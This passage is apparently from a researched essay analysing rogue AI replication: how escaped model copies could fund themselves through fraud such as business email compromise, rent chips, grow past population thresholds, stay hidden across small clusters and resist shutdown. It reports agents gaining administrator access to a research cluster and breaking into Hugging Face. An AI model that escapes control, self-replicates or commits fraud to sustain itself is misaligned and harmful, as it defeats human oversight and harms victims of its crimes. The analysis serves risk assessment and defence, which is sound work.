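Those findings are now about nine months old, and METR predicted in May that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially within months. In July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which is far more than an ordinary user's share of the hardware. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities agents need for AI research were also getting harder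 to measure. Safeguards have improved since the spring too, at least at OpenAI, so it isn't clear whether a rogue deployment would last longer now than in March.

More frequent inspections could answer that. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the heads of frontier AI companies have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and examine how companies monitor their internal agents and what those agents have permission to do.

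## How much could escaped copies do with the hardware they could get?

Escaped copies would probably have a tiny fraction of the hardware that the leading AI companies use. With an income of $240 million a year, they could rent enough chips to run about 300 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, or 10,000 copies of a small one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 170 times as much computing power as those chips. Escaped copies are therefore unlikely to overtake the companies, but they could still commit fraud or break into computers, and they might be very hard to get rid of.

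### How one copy could become many

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. In this scenario, a model gets loose when its developer publishes the weights, a thief takes them, or the model copies itself out. Agents based on the model then earn money, perhaps through fraud, and spend it on chips to run more copies, which earn more money. To avoid being shut down, the agents spread across many small, hidden clusters.

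METR found no decisive barrier to escaped copies operating on a large scale. One way it said they could earn money was business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send them money. METR estimated that copies with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought the copies could become numerous enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

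Pan and colleagues summarise a similar loop that Google DeepMind and others proposed in 2023, in which the agents also improve themselves. DeepMind's tests covered small parts of the loop, such as installing a 7-billion-parameter model on a rented machine and using it to answer a simple question.

A model that can install copies of itself, and even pass every test in AISI's *RepliBench*, could still fail to multiply if its copies earned less than they cost.

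Several of METR's inputs are now out of date. Agents that could break into a computer and install a working model on it were hypothetical in 2024, but Palisade's agents have since done this in tests. The best models also seem to need more memory than they did then. GPT-4o would take up about 100 GB at 4 bits per parameter if it had 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimated in 2024, while K3 takes up 1.56 TB. A given number of chips can therefore run fewer copies of a frontier-sized model, though each copy is much more capable.

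The revenue estimate is the least certain input, and newer data on chips can't make it more certain. It depends on how much of a criminal market the agents could win from human criminals, who can use AI too, and on how banks and companies would respond to a sudden rise in fraud.

METR gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats, and much of its published work in 2026 is about agents inside AI companies and AI that speeds up AI research. This seems reasonable. Agents inside a company already have access to far more chips than an escaped copy is likely to get. And if a model can run a criminal business by itself, human criminals, who already have bank accounts, can probably use one like it.

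### What $240 million a year would run

Renting 10,000 H100s at the price of actual deals in October 2026 would cost about $240 million a year, within the range of METR's revenue estimate. The table shows how many copies the same money could run on different hardware.

| Model | Hardware for one copy | Copies for $240 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 H100 | 10,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 H100s | 312 |
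| Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | 315 |
| GPT-5.5, at the top of Li's size range and stored at 16 bits | 112 B300s | 22 |

These calculations assume that the agents spend all their income on chips, that providers have enough chips to rent out, and that nobody shuts anything down, so they are not a forecast.

One copy can also serve several agents at once, though they have to share its cache. If each copy ran on a cluster like Hyperstack's, the 312 copies could support from about 300 agents with long contexts to about 15,000 with very short ones. The lower end of METR's population estimate looks possible with a model this large, but millions of agents would take a much higher income or models that are much cheaper to run.

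### Would the population grow or shrink?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could pay to copy itself. It first has to earn enough to cover its running costs, including inference, storage and transaction fees. Once it has saved enough, it can buy another place to run and install a copy there. The copy keeps its own wallet and earnings.

The speed of this process depends heavily on profit. Suppose a copy of K3 costs $2,100 a day to run, earns 10% more than that, and saves a month's rent before it starts another copy. Saving that much would take 300 days. The population would grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year, more slowly than the world's stock of AI computing power, which roughly tripled in 2025.

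If each copy earned twice its costs, it could start another every month, and one copy would become more than 4,000 within a year. But those copies would have to earn over $6 billion a year between them, far more than METR's estimate for email fraud. They would probably run out of profitable work long before that.

Competition from hosted models would also keep profits from lawful work low. The agents wouldn't pay rent on stolen hardware, but its owner could take it back at any time.

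Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, include these losses in a simple model of population growth:

*change in population per round = N × (κp − μ)*

Here N is the number of agents, and p is the chance that an attempt to add more agents succeeds. After a success, the population gains κ new agents for each existing one. In every round it loses a fraction μ of its agents, for example because they run out of money or someone shuts them down. The population grows only if p is greater than μ ÷ κ.

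If agents work separately, their number doesn't affect whether the population grows. Suppose 20% of attempts must succeed for additions to match losses, but only 10% do. Populations of ten and ten thousand agents would then both decline, because additions and losses are both proportional to the population.

Agents that work together may do better in a larger group, because they can try more approaches and share what they find. Crawley and Tanaka represent this with

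*p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)*

where p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much the agents gain from collaboration. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20%, and β is 0.035, so doubling the group lowers its failure rate by only about 2.4%. Even this small gain is enough to create a threshold. A population of fewer than about 463 agents shrinks, while a larger one grows, although the individual agents are no more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after an American zoologist who studied how animals benefit from living in groups.

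A company that tested only 16 such agents would see that they couldn't sustain a population, and might wrongly conclude that 1,000 couldn't either. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and re-estimating the threshold for each new generation of models.

The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the collaboration gain raises it from 463 to about 13,400 agents. If faster shutdowns required attempts to succeed 30% of the time instead of 20%, it would rise to about 21,000. Moderate improvements in finding and stopping rogue agents could therefore raise the threshold substantially, at least in this model.

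Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for discussion and don't claim that current agents are near a threshold. Two of its assumptions favour growth. The first is that hardware is unlimited, though exposed GPU servers are scarce. The second is that a large population loses the same fraction of its members as a small one, though 10,000 agents would probably attract much more attention than ten.

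There is also little data on how much large groups of agents gain from collaborating on hacking. OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents, according to Crawley and Tanaka, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem.

### Would an escaped model fall behind?

Jan Leike argued in 2023 that an escaped model would probably become obsolete. To keep up with AI companies, it would need a very large number of GPUs and world-class skill in machine learning. If it could improve itself, its original developer could use the same ability with far more hardware. The model would also have to make sure an improved version kept its goals, a problem AI researchers haven't solved for their own models.

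Data on computing power support him. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
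| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the unit measures a chip's 8-bit operations per second relative to an H100's. It doesn't measure memory, so dividing OpenAI's total by 32 wouldn't give the number of K3 copies OpenAI could run.

OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. At that share, it would have ended the year with nearly 90 times the research capacity of escaped copies that stopped earning money and used all 10,000 H100s from the earlier calculation for research. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued, the escaped copies would have to quadruple their own computing power every year to keep the ratio from growing.

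Most of the world's AI computing power was outside these five developers, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The five estimates in the table add up to about 38% of that. If chips take six months instead of three to install after being sold, the world total falls to about 12 million and the developers' share rises to roughly half.

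Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that share also holds for the chips in operation, everyone else owned about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, over 400 times what 10,000 H100s provide. That is enough for a sizeable population of rogue agents, but most of this hardware already has paying users, and the agents would have to outbid them or break in.

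The leading companies may also leave less computing power for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In a simple scenario from Epoch AI, they start at 20%, their computing power grows a third faster than the world's, and they have about 80% of the total within five years. Growth that fast may be impossible to sustain, but even a smaller shift would strengthen the hardware argument.

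Leike's argument is strongest for an escaped model that keeps using its own weights. An agent that switched to each new open-weight model could stay a few months behind the frontier without training anything. But if the model had escaped to preserve its goals, switching might defeat that purpose, since the new model could have different goals.

The gap in hardware would also matter less if companies or governments slowed down AI development. Escaped agents wouldn't be bound by the slowdown, and people might be reluctant to pause if they needed better AI to defend themselves. People who make this argument worry that rogue agents would make a slowdown harder to carry out, whether or not the agents could catch up. The opposing view is that governments able to enforce a worldwide slowdown could probably also keep most chips away from rogue agents.

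### What harm could a smaller population do?

Many kinds of harm don't require the best model or the most chips. Leike thought an escaped model might do no more than earn enough to pay its cloud bills, perhaps through crime. He thought this could cause a lot of chaos, though it wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic.

Small models could make this kind of crime more widespread. For the price of running one copy of K3, an agent could rent about 32 H100s and run a small model on each. The copies could work on different targets, and losing one GPU would stop only one copy. The Toronto worm used a model that fits on a single GPU to break into poorly secured machines.

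Defenders would have more copies of better models, which they could use to find and fix security flaws before weaker agents found them. This should work well for large technology companies, but many organisations are slow to install fixes, and some run software that no longer gets any, which leaves them open to attack.

An attack also needs hardware only while it is under way. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did most of their damage in three days. A population of copies that couldn't pay a year's bills might still last long enough to do something similar, if it was skilled enough and could get the hardware for those few days.

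More ambitious plans, such as taking over a large part of the economy, would probably need far more agents for far longer. These agents would be easier to notice, partly because any large cluster draws a lot of electricity in one place. Hardware requirements are therefore a better defence against a lasting rise to power than against a burst of crime.

### Could anyone shut all the copies down?

Air and colleagues write that "there is no single off switch" once an agent has left its original system and begun to replicate. Finding every copy would be easier with a large model than with one that could run on a home gaming computer.

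Suppose defenders found and stopped 10% of the remaining copies every day, and the copies didn't replace their losses. The 312 copies of K3 would be down to about one after 55 days, and the 10,000 copies of the small model after 87 days. Starting with 32 times as many copies would add only about a month. For the group to survive indefinitely, each copy would have to start a new one every ten days on average.

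Stopping the running copies might not be enough, because a human who had kept the weights could start the model again later.

Companies are building tools to stop agents, but most work only on systems the company controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. This could stop an agent that depends on a customer's accounts, but not a copy running on a stranger's GPU.

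Chips could have a more general off switch. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all advanced chips. Even then, the millions of GPUs already sold without it could keep running small models for years.

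Agents are probably easier to limit before they escape. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that organisations cap the number of agents, the resources they can use and their total spending. According to the paper, probably nobody could enforce a shutdown everywhere once a self-sustaining population was in the wild.

Governments might consider more drastic steps if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one. An electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over a huge area, and hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on the internet. Either of the first two options could therefore do enormous harm to people,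 and neither would make sense against a few hundred copies committing fraud.
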